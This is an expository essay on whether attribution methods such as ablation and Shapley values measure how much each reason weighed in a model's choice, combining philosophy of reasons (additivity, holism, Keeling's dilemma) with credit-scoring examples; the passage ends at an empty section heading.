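# Attribution Methods as Measures of How Much Each Reason Weighed in a Model's Choice

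## Reasons, weights and attribution scores

An attribution method takes one output of a model, such as a credit score or a recommendation, and divides it among the inputs. Each input receives a number, positive if it raised the output and negative if it lowered it. Researchers developed these methods because many models are too complicated to explain by reading their formulas, and because people want to know why a model led a bank to refuse them a loan. Readers may take the numbers as weights, with the applicant's income counting for the loan and missed payments counting against it. People describe their own choices similarly when they say that a promise weighed more with them than the trouble of keeping it. Whether attribution scores measure weight in this sense depends partly on statistics and partly on what a reason is.

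Laws in the United States and the European Union can require an account of what actually affected a decision, which attribution scores appear to provide. In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender that refuses credit either to state specific reasons or to tell the applicant of the right to obtain them. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) explains that these reasons must relate to factors the lender actually considered or scored. In the European Union, the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025, in a case involving the credit-assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet, that whoever controls the data must describe the procedure and principles actually applied in an automated decision, so that the person can understand which personal data were used and how. The court thought it could also be appropriate to say how much a change in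 the data would have changed the result.

### The promise example

Consider an assistant, a program that advises its user whether to keep an appointment. It works from three facts, and each letter below is 1 if the fact holds and 0 if it does not:

- P: the user promised to go.
- D: somebody extracted that promise with threats.
- C: going is costly.

The assistant computes the score

f = 6P(1 − D) − 4C

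and advises going if the score is positive. A free promise adds 6, a cost takes off 4, and a threat multiplies the promise's 6 by zero.

Suppose all three facts hold. The score is 6 × 1 × 0 − 4 = −4, and the assistant advises against going. How much did the promise weigh?

One person might say the promise weighed 6, because the formula multiplies a promise by 6. Another might say 0, because removing the promise while keeping the threat and the cost leaves the score at −4. A third might say the promise had some weight, which the threat then cancelled, since without the threat the score would have been 2 and the advice "go". All three agree about how the model works. They have the whole formula and can compute its output for every case, so studying it further won't settle the question.

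The example adapts one that philosophers use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* discusses Jonathan Dancy's suggestion that a promise is generally a reason to do what one promised, but a coerced promise may be no reason at all. On that view the threat is a disabler, meaning that it stops the promise from counting but does not itself count for or against going. One could hold instead that a coerced promise keeps a little of its force, but the formula f gives it none.

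### Kinds of reason

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of reason. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, even if nobody acts on it. A motivating reason is a consideration in the light of which someone acts, whether or not it is a good one. A merely explanatory reason is part of why the action happened, but need not have favoured the action or motivated the agent. For example, Othello kills Desdemona because he thinks she has been unfaithful. She has not been, so he has no normative reason to kill her, leaving aside whether infidelity could ever favour murder. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, and his belief in it explains the killing. Constantine Sandis gives another example in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?* (2021). If he misses a lecture because he overslept, oversleeping explains his absence but is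 not a reason for which he stayed away. It would be a reason for which he acted if he went to the doctor about constantly oversleeping.

In the assistant's case, the coerced promise is not a normative reason to go, on the view built into f. A developer's decision to write 6 instead of 3 may help explain the advice in some other case, but it has no bearing on whether the user should go. Whether the promise could be a motivating reason for the assistant depends on whether a program can act in light of any consideration, which is disputed.

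A consideration can also have weight in a choice and be outweighed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who thinks of hoovering early in the morning and knows that the noise will disturb a considerate neighbour. If she hoovers anyway, she does not act for that reason, but she may still have given it some weight. The assistant's scoring is roughly parallel. When the user promised freely and going is costly, the score is 2 and the advice is to go, although the cost took 4 points off. So a full account of how much each consideration weighed has to include those that counted against the choice.

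According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "weight" is just a way to talk about how much something directly matters. The word "directly" excludes things like the threat, which affects the outcome only through what it does to the promise. The entry also describes a normative perspective, such as morality or prudence, as a function that takes in considerations and returns verdicts such as "permissible" or "required". A model is also a function from inputs to an output, so one can ask of either how much each input mattered.

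The two functions can differ, however. An assistant that multiplied free promises by 1 would advise breaking them whenever going was burdensome. An accurate account of that assistant would give the promise a small number, but it would be a poor account of how much promises matter morally.

### Features, outputs and attribution scores

A feature is an input to a model. In credit scoring it may be a field in the applicant's record, in a text classifier a word or a sentence, and in the promise example it is P, D or C. Someone has to decide what counts as one feature, and the choice can matter. Sudjianto and Burakov treat an applicant's credit limit, balance and utilisation (the share of the limit in use) as a single block, because any two of them determine the third. A developer could also replace P and D with two features, "free promise" and "coerced promise". The formula would then be a plain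 sum and the coerced promise would contribute zero, so the question of what the promise did apart from the threat would not arise.

The output is the number that the method divides up, and it also has to be chosen. The assistant produces both a score and a verdict, "go" or "don't go". When all three facts hold, removing the cost raises the score from −4 to 0, but the verdict stays "don't go" because 0 is not positive.

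An attribution score is the number a method gives to one feature as its share in one output. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, state the usual form. For a model f and an input x with M features, additive feature attributions consist of a reference amount φ₀ and one number φᵢ for each feature, such that

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M.

The reference amount is typically the model's average output or its output for a neutral baseline input, such as an empty string for a text classifier. The scores have to add up to the difference between the actual output and the reference amount.

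For the assistant, the obvious baseline is a case with no promise, no threat and no cost, where f = 0. The scores for P, D and C must then sum to −4. That requirement rules out very little:

| Promise (P) | Threat (D) | Cost (C) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| 6 | −6 | −4 | −4 |
| 3 | −3 | −4 | −4 |

Each row adds up correctly and matches something a sensible person might say about the promise. Only the cost gets the same number in every row, because its effect in this formula doesn't depend on the other two facts. Attribution methods differ in the rule they use to choose among these divisions.

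### General weight and weight in the case

Some of the disagreement about the promise comes from an ambiguity in the word "weight". It can mean a factor's general weight, which is how strongly a model responds to the factor across cases. In a simple formula, this is the factor's coefficient. It can also mean the factor's weight in the case, which is what it contributed to one particular output. Attribution scores are meant to measure weight in the case. *A unified approach to interpreting model predictions*, which presented the popular method SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), describes it as assigning each feature an importance "for a particular prediction".

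Even general weight is harder to read off a formula than it looks. Rousseeuw (2024), in *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot*, starts from a formula that predicts a car's horsepower:

2.466 × top speed − 13.13 × length + 0.063 × displacement − 206.9

Length has by far the largest coefficient, partly because the formula measures it in metres. In centimetres the coefficient would be about −0.13, and every prediction would stay the same. Rousseeuw avoids this problem by using prediction terms. The term for variable j is bⱼ(xⱼ − x̄ⱼ), the coefficient times this case's value minus the average. All the terms are in the units of the prediction, so one can compare them. The spread of a term across many cases is a reasonable measure of how much its variable matters in general.

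The same term gives the variable's weight in a single case. Rousseeuw fits a model to 1,000 German loan applications and finds that the purpose of the loan has the largest effect overall. The first applicant in the data is a woman in her sixties who wants a small, short loan to buy a television. All her terms are above average except the one for her high interest rate, and her predicted chance of success is over 90%. Explaining her result requires her own terms as well as the general ranking.

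A variation on the assistant shows how far the two kinds of weight can diverge. Drop the threat from the formula and add a minor consideration F, that a friend will be there:

g = 6P − 4C + F

The promise has the largest coefficient, but if the user never promised, P is 0 and the promise contributes 6 × 0 = 0. Suppose instead that the user did promise, going is costly and a friend will be there, so g = 3. Suppose also that everyone who consults this assistant has promised to go, a quarter of them face a cost, and half have a friend attending. Rousseeuw's terms are then as follows.

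| Fact | Coefficient | Value here | Average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise (P) | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cost (C) | −4 | 1 | 0.25 | −3 |
| Friend (F) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The contributions sum to −2.5, the difference between this user's score of 3 and the average score of 5.5. The promise contributes nothing, even though it is present and has the largest coefficient, because it does not distinguish this user from the rest. Against a baseline with no promise, no cost and no friend, the contributions would have been 6, −4 and 1. Both lists are correct, but they use different baselines, and someone who asks "how much did the promise weigh?" has not said which baseline they mean.

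Credit scoring has a long-standing version of the same contrast. Traditional "weight of evidence" compares how common a characteristic is among people who default and people who do not. It gives 85% utilisation the same value for every applicant, whether they have a clean fifteen-year record or a two-year record with recent late payments. Sudjianto and Burakov study a conditional version, which measures what the characteristic adds once the rest of the applicant's record is known. In their illustration, applicants with the same remaining record default 10% of the time, and learning about the revolving credit raises this to 20%. That multiplies the odds of default by 2.25, and the natural logarithm of 2.25, 0.81, is the characteristic's weight of evidence for this applicant.

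They separate this number from the reasons a lender gives for a refusal, which account for the gap between the applicant's score and the scores of people who passed. That gap depends on the comparison group. One simulated applicant had a recent serious delinquency and used 53% of the available credit. The delinquency contributed most to the gap when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, but revolving credit contributed most when the comparison was with passing applicants who had more similar delinquency histories. The applicant and the model were the same in both comparisons.

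In a linear formula like g, the only choice to make is the baseline. Once that is fixed, each factor contributes its coefficient times its distance from the baseline, and the contributions add up to the difference in score. In the original score f, the 6 multiplies the product P(1 − D), not the promise alone. Adding a promise raises the score by 6 when there is no threat and by 0 when there is one, so even with the baseline fixed at no promise, no threat and no cost, the formula has no single number for the promise. Attribution methods are most useful in this situation, but their answers are also most open to question here.

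### Two questions about the scores

Attribution scores can describe a model incorrectly. Merrick and Taly consider a model that makes hiring recommendations for a moving company based only on whether the applicant is a man. For a man who is also a good lifter, one version of SHAP gives "is male" and "is good lifter" 0.05 each. This happens because of how that version handles missing information. Every good lifter in the example's data is a man, so knowing that someone lifts well is enough to predict a recommendation. Another method, IME, gives 0.5 to being male and 0 to lifting, which seems right for a model that ignores lifting.

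The other question is whether the scores measure the weight of a reason. Even if 0.5 and 0 are exactly right for the hiring model, they measure what drove the recommendation. Being a man is not a good reason to hire someone to carry furniture, and people who ask for the reasons behind a decision often mean good, or normative, reasons. The same problem can arise in the promise example. An assistant that ignored threats and computed 6P − 4C would score the coerced promise at 6 and advise going. A faithful attribution would also be 6, even if the promise gave the user no reason to go.

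Motivating reasons raise a different difficulty, because it is unclear whether a model has any. Some researchers still describe models in terms of reasons. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) interprets neurons, the small computing units inside a network, as reasons. It represents each reason as a vector, a list of numbers, and combines reasons by adding the vectors, on the idea that reasons might add up much as physical forces do. If they do, additive scores at least have the right form. Many philosophers doubt it, and those who accept holism hold that the same fact can be a strong reason in one setting and no reason in another. A promise that counts for 6 when it is free and for nothing when it is coerced fits their description, and it is not obvious that any of the numbers that sum to −4 is its weight.

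## How philosophers think reasons combine

Weighing the reasons for and against an act often feels like adding up the weight on each side and choosing the side with more. According to the additive model, this is literally how reasons combine. Much of the philosophical work on the subject presents cases that the model seems unable to handle or tries to explain those cases away.

### The additive model

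Geoff Keeling, in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, states the model formally before arguing against it. He breaks a situation down into n factors that matter to whether to do some act. For each factor, xᵢ is 1 if the factor obtains and −1 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is its weight. A positive weight means that the factor counts for the act when it obtains, and a negative weight means that it counts against. A person may do the act if

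w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > 0.

Keeling calls the threshold strict when the reasons for an act must outweigh the reasons against it, so the sum of their weights must be above 0. With a weak threshold, the sum only has to be at least 0, so a tie is enough.

One of his examples is deciding whether to go to the dentist, where it matters whether you have a toothache and whether you have to pay. Suppose the toothache has a weight of 5 and paying has a weight of −3.

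| | You have to pay | The appointment is free |
|---|---|---|
| Toothache | 5 − 3 = 2: go | 5 + 3 = 8: go |
| No toothache | −5 − 3 = −8: don't go | −5 + 3 = −2: don't go |

In this version of the model, not having a toothache is a reason of weight 5 against going. This assumption is questionable, and Keeling's argument depends on it.

The model also requires reasons to be separable, meaning that the weight of one reason doesn't depend on which other reasons are present or how much they weigh. For example, the toothache contributes 5 whether or not you have to pay.

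The model is appealing partly because it is simple and matches the experience of being pulled in different directions. It also supports a common kind of argument, which compares two cases that differ in a single factor. In 1975 James Rachels described one man who drowns his young cousin and another who sets out to do the same, finds his cousin already drowning, and stands by. Neither man seems to have behaved better than the other, so Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself, and hence none in euthanasia.

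Shelly Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected that arguments of this kind tacitly assume that the factors add up. In the promise example, if somebody compares two cases with a threat and no cost, one with a promise and one without, the assistant's score, 6P(1 − D) − 4C, is 0 in both. It would be a mistake to conclude that promises never matter to this assistant, because without the threat a promise adds 6. A pair of cases shows a factor's effect against one background, and the result carries over to other backgrounds only if the factor contributes the same amount in all of them.

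Kagan's objection means that one can't use paired cases to establish a factor's general weight without independent grounds for believing that reasons add up. It doesn't show that reasons fail to add up, or that killing is worse than letting die.

### Conditions and modifiers

Jonathan Dancy thinks a reason's weight depends on the background. He calls the additive picture, on which a reason keeps its weight whatever accompanies it, the "kitchen scale" model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the ways context can matter into conditions, which determine whether something counts as a reason at all, and modifiers, which make a reason stronger or weaker. The numbers below are only illustrations.

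| Role | Reason | Contextual fact | Weight without it | Weight with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabler | You promised | Somebody extracted the promise with threats | 6 | 0 |
| Enabler | It would benefit a creature | The creature is sentient | 0 | 6 |
| Amplifier | Someone needs help | Nobody else is around to help | 6 | 12 |
| Attenuator | Someone needs help | The predicament is their own fault | 6 | 3 |

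The sentience case comes from the encyclopedia, which uses it to explain why benefits to beavers might give us reasons when benefits to bacteria don't. The others are Dancy's. He also describes a case in which a reason changes direction. Someone's enjoyment of an activity is normally a reason to help them do it, but if they enjoy humiliating people, their enjoyment is a reason not to help. Some philosophers who accept holism don't consider this a genuine example of it.

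In a formula, a condition or modifier multiplies a reason's term, while a further reason adds a term of its own. The two can be hard to tell apart. Treating the threat in the promise example as a reason of 6 against going would still give a score of 6 − 6 − 4 = −4 when all three facts are present. The two treatments give different scores only when there is a threat and no promise. With the threat alone, the score is 0 if the threat is a disabler, since it has nothing to disable, and −6 if it is a reason against going. It seems odd for a threat that produced no promise to count against keeping an appointment, which favours treating it as a disabler.

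The most widely accepted argument for holism concerns personal relationships. In *A Holist Balance Scale*, Chris Tucker (2022) imagines he can save either his wife or two strangers. He may save his wife, although impartially there is twice as much reason to save the strangers. His marriage could be a separate reason, added to the reason to save a life, or it could amplify the reason his wife's wellbeing already gives him. On the first view, he might think he ought to save the strangers if he would lose only his wife, but he would lose his marriage too. Tucker finds this comically awkward. He thinks a husband would more naturally care about one thing, his wife, and care about her more because of their relationship.

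This argument isn't conclusive, since a relationship could be both a reason and an amplifier. But that would still be a form of holism.

Tucker nevertheless wants to keep the scales. He distinguishes a reason's default weight, which it has apart from any particular context, from its embedded weight, which it has after conditions and modifiers have affected it. Physical weight also depends on circumstances, since a body weighs less far from the Earth, but we can still weigh bodies on scales. So one can determine the embedded weights first and then add them.

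In the assistant's case, the promise has a default weight of 6 and an embedded weight of 0, the cost has an embedded weight of −4, and the threat has no weight of its own. The person who said the promise weighed 6 and the person who said it weighed 0 could then both be right, because the first gave its default weight and the second its embedded weight.

### Exclusionary reasons

Joseph Raz argued that some reasons are exclusionary, meaning that they are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, you promise your partner that you will consider only what is best for your daughter when you spend your bonus. You then see an espresso machine that you would love to own. Your promise rules out acting on your enjoyment of coffee, but that enjoyment is still a reason to buy the machine, and the promise doesn't make it a weaker one.

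Unlike disabling and attenuation, this leaves the balance of reasons unchanged. Suppose your enjoyment has a weight of 8 and nothing you could buy would benefit your daughter by more than 1. The balance favours the machine, but you should still spend the money on your daughter. A formula that produced only the verdict would drop the enjoyment either way, so you couldn't tell from it whether the enjoyment was excluded or disabled.

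Philosophers disagree about whether exclusionary reasons exist. On Raz's account, people sometimes ought to act against the balance of reasons. He thought this an advantage, while critics such as Ruth Chang regard it as a defect. Daniel Whiting objects that an exclusionary reason would have to be a reason not to act for some other reason, and that one can't do this for a reason. For example, I may have a reason not to buy the machine, but it is unclear how I could have a reason not to let the coffee be my reason for buying it. Sophie Keeling (not the Keeling of the dilemma) replies that we control which reasons we act on at least as much as we control our beliefs, which people readily assess as rational or irrational.

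A similar dispute arises about evidence. If somebody slipped a hallucinogen into your coffee, seeming to see a pink elephant is no longer evidence that there is one, so the drug is a disabler. A pilot might correctly calculate that there is enough fuel, then learn that at this altitude there is a 50% chance of hypoxia, which causes mistakes in reasoning. The calculation still proves that there is enough fuel, but perhaps the pilot should set it aside. On that interpretation, the news about hypoxia is an exclusionary reason.

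### Heat, rain and pain

Even without disablers, the weights of reasons that favour the same act don't always add up. In a well-known example from John Horty, heat and rain are each a reason not to go for an afternoon run, but together they may be a weaker reason than either alone because the rain makes the heat easier to bear. If each had a weight of 5, adding them would give 10, but their combined weight might be 3.

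In the other standard counterexample, the reasons overlap. The fact that shooting Vic would cause pain is a reason not to shoot him, and so is the fact that it would cause severe pain. If the severe pain has a weight of 10 and the pain a weight of 4, their combined weight is 10, not 14, because the severe pain already includes the pain.

Philosophers who want to keep addition generally reply that these cases involve adding the wrong things. Heat and rain matter to the runner only because they make running miserable. The fundamental reason is the misery, and 5, 5 and 3 are just amounts of misery in three situations, so there is nothing to add. Roger Crisp therefore looked for ultimate reasons, which he took to include honesty and justice, and expected additivity to hold for them.

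Shyam Nair, in *How Do Reasons Accrue?*, develops this reply but also finds a difficulty with it. He considers a restaurant and a cinema across a bridge with a $25 toll. Suppose the toll has a weight of 25 against crossing, and the film and the restaurant have weights of 20 and 15 in favor. Neither outing alone is worth the toll, but both together are, because 20 + 15 is more than 25. But if the film is only showing at the same time as the restaurant's only sitting, the two together are no better a reason to cross than the film alone.

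Nair argues that these reasons to cross derive from seeing the film and eating the meal, and in the second version you can't do both. But the reasons to cross are derivative in the first version too. The underlying reasons favour different acts, watching and eating, so a rule that adds only underlying reasons for the same act wouldn't explain why you should pay the toll. Nair suggests that reasons for different acts add up when you can do the acts together.

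Tucker's principle of Restricted Addition seems to solve this problem. Under this principle, reasons add up if they are fundamental, they don't overlap, conditions and modifiers stay fixed, and they favour a maximal option, which is roughly a complete plan that settles everything the person could do. The plan "cross, see the film and eat" scores 20 + 15 − 25 = 10. If the times clash, that plan isn't available, and the best remaining plan that involves crossing scores 20 − 25 = −5.

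The restriction on overlap also applies to physical weights. Adding the weight of a phone's top 60% to the weight of its bottom 60% counts the middle 20% twice, so the weight of that middle part has to be subtracted once to get the phone's total weight.

One of Tucker's own cases is harder because it has neither overlap nor derivative reasons. A benefit to Bert or Ernie alone would have a weight of 10, but a benefit to both has a weight of only 18, since each additional benefit matters a little less. Tucker proposes that the reasons attenuate each other, so each weighs 9 when both are present.

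This saves addition, but the same move could save it from almost any counterexample. Dalia Drai had already objected that there is no principled way to assign default weights if context can change them like this. Tucker replies that we can work backwards from which acts are permissible to the weights that would explain them, much as scientists infer unobserved quantities from their effects. But more than one set of weights may fit the same verdicts. The benefits to Bert and Ernie could weigh 10 and 8 instead of 9 and 9, with the same total. Equal shares are natural here because the two benefits are alike, and Shapley values, which come from game theory, would also give each 9. If the benefits were of different kinds, it would be much less clear how to divide the missing 2.

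Wolfgang Schwarz treats additivity as a constraint on how to think systematically rather than a discovery about value. In his view, if the things on a list of what ultimately matters don't combine additively, one should revise the list. For example, happiness may seem to have no fixed value, because it seems good for a virtuous person to be happy and bad for a vicious person to be. Schwarz would say that what matters is whether people get what they deserve. Additivity is then compatible with nearly any verdict, but it no longer implies that the considerations people actually mention have separate weights.

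By contrast, Campbell Brown (2014) holds in *The composition of reasons* that several reasons make up a further, complex reason, and that their combined weight is the weight of that complex reason. He takes the whole to be more fundamental than its parts. Heat and rain together would then weigh 3, but there might be no fact about how much of that weight came from the heat.

All of this assumes that each reason has one weight. Josh Gert distinguishes a reason's justifying weight, which is how well it makes an act permissible, from its requiring weight, which is how well it makes the alternatives impermissible. For example, someone might be able to save a child from a fire but be severely burned doing it. Avoiding the burns might have a justifying weight of 500 and a requiring weight of 5, while saving the child's life has 100 of each. Standing by is permissible because the justifying weight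 of avoiding the burns (500) is more than the requiring weight of saving the child (100). Saving the child is also permissible, because its justifying weight (100) is more than the requiring weight of avoiding the burns (5). If Gert is right, one number can't express how much the burns matter.

### When strengths add

Restricted Addition gives conditions for adding but doesn't explain where the numbers come from. Nair (2021), in *"Adding Up" Reasons*, addresses both issues with tools from the theory of evidence. He starts with reasons for belief. Let H be a hypothesis, E a piece of evidence and Pr a person's rational degrees of confidence. E is a reason to believe H if it makes H more probable, and its strength is

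l(H, E) = log [Pr(E | H) / Pr(E | not-H)].

If E is equally likely whether or not H is true, the ratio is 1 and the strength is 0. If E is more likely when H is true, the strength is positive. This strength is the same kind of quantity as the weight of evidence in credit scoring, where H is the hypothesis that the applicant will default.

Now add a second piece of evidence, E′. The probability of both given H is Pr(E | H) × Pr(E′ | H and E), and the same holds for not-H. Dividing one by the other and taking logarithms turns the products into a sum:

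l(H, E and E′) = l(H, E) + log [Pr(E′ | H and E) / Pr(E′ | not-H and E)].

The last term is what E′ contributes once E is known. If E and E′ are independent given H and also given not-H, that term equals l(H, E′), so the strengths add.

In Nair's example, you seem to remember from a documentary and from a travel guide that a bird's feathers are white, while a friend remembers from a textbook that they are black. Suppose each of your memories is 3 times as likely if the feathers are white, your friend's is 5 times as likely if they are black, and these are the only possible colours. In natural logarithms, each of your memories has a strength of 1.1 for white, and your friend's has a strength of 1.6 for black. Your friend's memory outweighs either of yours alone, but yours together outweigh it by 2.2 to 1.6. If the travel guide had copied the documentary, the guide would add little or nothing.

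The same measure handles a case in which two reasons cancel out. John and Bill avoid each other, and you wonder whether exactly one of them will come to a party. Say each has a 30% chance of coming, with a 1% chance that both will. The probability that exactly one comes is 58%. Learning only that John is coming, or only that Bill is, raises it to about 97%, but learning that both are coming lowers it to 0. The strengths don't add because the two pieces of evidence aren't independent, since if exactly one of them comes and it is John, it can't also be Bill.

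Extending this to action is harder. Evidence is symmetric, in that if E makes H more probable then H makes E more probable, whereas reasons for action are not. My promise to help Callie move is a reason for me to help her, but my helping isn't a reason for having promised. Stephen Kearns and Daniel Star propose that a reason to act is evidence that one ought to act. But then facts about what one ought to do come first, and reasons can't easily explain them. Nair also points to work by Itai Sher that uses utilities as well as probabilities. It gives precise conditions for adding reasons for action, but assumes that such reasons have numerical strengths.

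Schwarz, in *Nair on adding up reasons*, raises several objections to Nair's account. If you are already certain of some evidence E, its probability is 1 whether or not a hypothesis H is true, so on Nair's simplest theory E can't be a reason to believe anything. Schwarz thinks one could avoid this by using objective probabilities in place of a person's confidence. He worries more generally that there are several reasonable measures of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and no obvious way to choose among them. He also doubts that reasons for action are evidence of what one ought to do, because there may be good reasons for the second-best of three options even when it is clear that one ought to choose the best.

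### Keeling's dilemma

Keeling's argument is about what the additive model can represent at all. Two factors produce four possible situations. For each situation, the table shows the weighted sum and the verdict that each of three patterns of reasons requires.

| Which factors obtain | Sum | Exactly one of two | Either is enough | Both needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | w₁ + w₂ | No | Yes | Yes |
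| Only the first | w₁ − w₂ | Yes | Yes | No |
| Only the second | w₂ − w₁ | Yes | Yes | No |
| Neither | −w₁ − w₂ | No | No | No |

For "exactly one of two", Keeling imagines a bomb that goes off if two switches, one in London and one in Chicago, are in opposite positions. Both are up, and two villains each plan to flip one at midnight. We should panic if exactly one villain gets past the guards. No weights can produce this pattern. The weak threshold requires the sums in the first and last rows to both be negative, but they are the same number with opposite signs, so they can't be. The strict threshold requires the sums in the middle rows to both be positive, which is impossible for the same reason.

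Keeling doesn't think this refutes the additive model. A defender of the model can reply that the real reason to panic is that the bomb will explode. On this view, the villains' movements matter only because they determine whether it does.

The other two patterns are more ordinary. For "both needed", suppose you are meeting a secret agent who will be wearing a grey trenchcoat and a nuclear disarmament badge. You should believe that a woman in the pub is the agent only if she is wearing both. For "either is enough", you should give money to a homeless person if you promised your grandmother that you would, or if it would be kind, or both.

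The middle rows decide these cases too. Their sums, w₁ − w₂ and w₂ − w₁, are opposites. If the weights are unequal, one sum is positive and the other negative, so the result follows the heavier factor and the model represents neither pattern. If the weights are equal, both sums are 0. "Either is enough" requires both rows to pass, so it needs the weak threshold, which counts 0 as passing. "Both needed" requires both rows to fail, so it needs the strict threshold, which counts 0 as failing. A model with one threshold therefore can't represent both patterns.

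### Can the additive model be repaired?

Using the weak threshold for some cases and the strict one for others would fit the verdicts, but something has to determine which threshold applies. The weights can't determine this, because they are equal in both patterns. It would be circular to say that the weak threshold applies because either factor is enough, since the threshold is supposed to explain why either factor is enough.

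Making the weights imprecise doesn't help either. Suppose each of two reasons weighs between 0.5 and 1, and only one of them obtains. The sum is then between −0.5 and 0.5. Both reasons are needed if the sum must be positive for every value in the range, but either is enough if it only has to be positive for some value. Choosing between these rules raises the same problem as choosing between thresholds.

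Scoring an absent factor as 0 instead of −1 is more promising. It seems natural, because not having promised to give money isn't usually a reason against giving it. With weights of 10 for the promise and 10 for kindness, the sum is 10 if one obtains, 20 if both do, and 0 if neither does, so the strict threshold gives the right result for "either is enough". It still fails for "both needed", because each factor must score 0 or less if neither is enough alone, and two such scores can't add up to more than 0. The weak threshold does worse, since it permits the act when nothing counts in its favour.

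One can also add a bias, a fixed number b that doesn't depend on the factors. If absent factors score −1, no single b works for both patterns. Adding the two middle rows cancels the weights and leaves 2b, which must be positive if either factor is enough and 0 or less if both are needed. Keeling concludes that the bias would have to change from case to case, and that the same circularity would follow.

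He concedes in a footnote, however, that a bias does solve the problem if absent factors score 0. The bias need not change in that version. With b = −1, weights of 2 and 2 give −1 for neither factor, 1 for one and 3 for both, so either factor is enough. Weights of 0.6 and 0.6 give −1, −0.4 and 0.2, so both are needed.

Keeling's remaining objection is that the bias is one reason too many, because nothing in our deliberations corresponds to it. But in many cases something does, such as the toll in Nair's example, which reduces the value of crossing by 25 and is why the film and the restaurant are both needed. Keeling's proof excludes such cases by assuming that all other considerations are exactly balanced, and he sees no obvious reason to doubt this in his examples.

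But in the pub the starting odds are uneven, since most women in pubs aren't secret agents. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 99, and the coat and the badge are each 20 times as likely on an agent as on anyone else. In natural logarithms, the starting odds are −4.6 and each clue adds 3.0. One clue brings the total to −1.6, and both bring it to 1.4, which is a probability of about 80%. The starting odds act as a bias, and including them isn't circular. If they had been 1 to 4, as they might be for a teenage son and marijuana, either of two equally strong clues would have been enough.

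In another pair of Keeling's cases, the same two reasons seem to combine in different ways. In the first, a witness should affirm that she saw the defendant plotting against the state only if doing so would be both honest and just, because the state may be illegitimate. In the second, an examiner has swapped your low mark with your friend's high one and won't correct it. You should tell your friend, and either honesty or justice would be enough reason to do so. If the bias is the same in both cases, honesty and justice must weigh more in the friend's case than in the witness's.

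A holist can accept that. Someone who wants fixed weights could say that the cases involve different considerations. The alternative to honesty in court is a lie, whereas the alternative to telling your friend is silence, and lying may count heavily against an act while silence hardly counts at all. This keeps the weights fixed, but it requires describing the considerations more finely than "honesty" and "justice".

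## Ablation and Shapley values

The simplest way to find out how much a consideration mattered is ablation, which means running the model on the full case, removing the consideration, running the model again and recording the difference. In the promise example, the assistant's score is 6P(1 − D) − 4C, which is −4 when there is a promise, a threat and a cost. Removing a consideration there means setting its letter to 0. For an input such as income, it is less obvious what removal means, and the measured difference depends on how removal is defined.

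| Removed | Score without it | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|
| Promise (P) | −4 | 0 |
| Threat (D) | 2 | −6 |
| Cost (C) | 0 | −4 |

The ablation scores sum to −10, although the output is only −4. Removing the threat lets the promise add its 6, so the threat's score includes an extra −6. Removing the promise while the threat is present changes nothing, so the promise scores 0 and does not offset the −6.

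One can also start from an empty case and add a single consideration. A promise alone scores 6, a threat alone 0 and a cost alone −4, for a total of 2. *WeightedSHAP* (Kwon and Zou, 2022) cites earlier work in machine learning that used each measure, or something close to it.

Adding a consideration to an empty case resembles finding what Tucker calls its default weight, and ablation resembles finding its embedded weight. The promise matches exactly, with a default weight of 6 and an embedded weight of 0. The threat fits less well. On Tucker's account a disabler has no weight of its own, but ablation gives the threat −6 because it measures every difference a consideration makes, including by cancelling something else.

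Ablation can also give strange results when considerations overlap. In Horty's example, heat and rain are each a reason of weight 5 not to run, but together they weigh only 3. Removing the heat raises the case against running from 3 to 5, so ablation scores the heat as a reason of weight 2 to run, and scores the rain the same way. If you gave money to a homeless person because you had promised to and because it was kind, and either reason would have been enough, removing one doesn't change the verdict. Ablation then scores both reasons 0, even though you gave the money because of them.

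### Averaging over orders

The Shapley value is a compromise between ablation and adding each consideration alone. The method starts with no considerations, adds them one at a time, and records how much the score changes with each addition. These changes depend on the order, so the method averages them over every possible order.

| Order of arrival | Promise | Threat | Cost | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
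| P, D, C | 6 | −6 | −4 | −4 |
| P, C, D | 6 | −6 | −4 | −4 |
| C, P, D | 6 | −6 | −4 | −4 |
| D, P, C | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| D, C, P | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| C, D, P | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Average | 3 | −3 | −4 | −4 |

Each row sums to −4 because its changes move the score in steps from 0 for the empty case to −4 for the full case. The averages therefore also sum to −4.

To write this as a formula, let n be the number of considerations, S any set of them that leaves out consideration i, |S| the number of members in S, and v(S) the model's output when only the members of S are present. The Shapley value of i is

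φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every such set S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. With three considerations, that share is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set with one member and 1/3 for the set with two. The promise adds 6 to the empty set, 0 to the threat, 6 to the cost and 0 to the threat and cost together, so its value is 6/3 + 0/6 + 6/6 + 0/3 = 3.

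Kwon and Zou express the same average as an equally weighted mean of a consideration's average contributions when none of the others is present, when one is, when two are, and so on. For the promise, these average contributions are 6, 3 and 0. The first is the effect of adding the promise alone, and the last is the effect measured by ablation.

This is why the benefits to Bert and Ernie get 9 each, halfway between 10 and 8. Heat and rain get 1.5 each as reasons not to run, halfway between 5 and −2. The 1.5 is harder to interpret, because adding heat never strengthens the case against running by 1.5. Similarly, adding a promise changes the assistant's score by 6 or 0, never by 3.

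### What the axioms would claim about reasons

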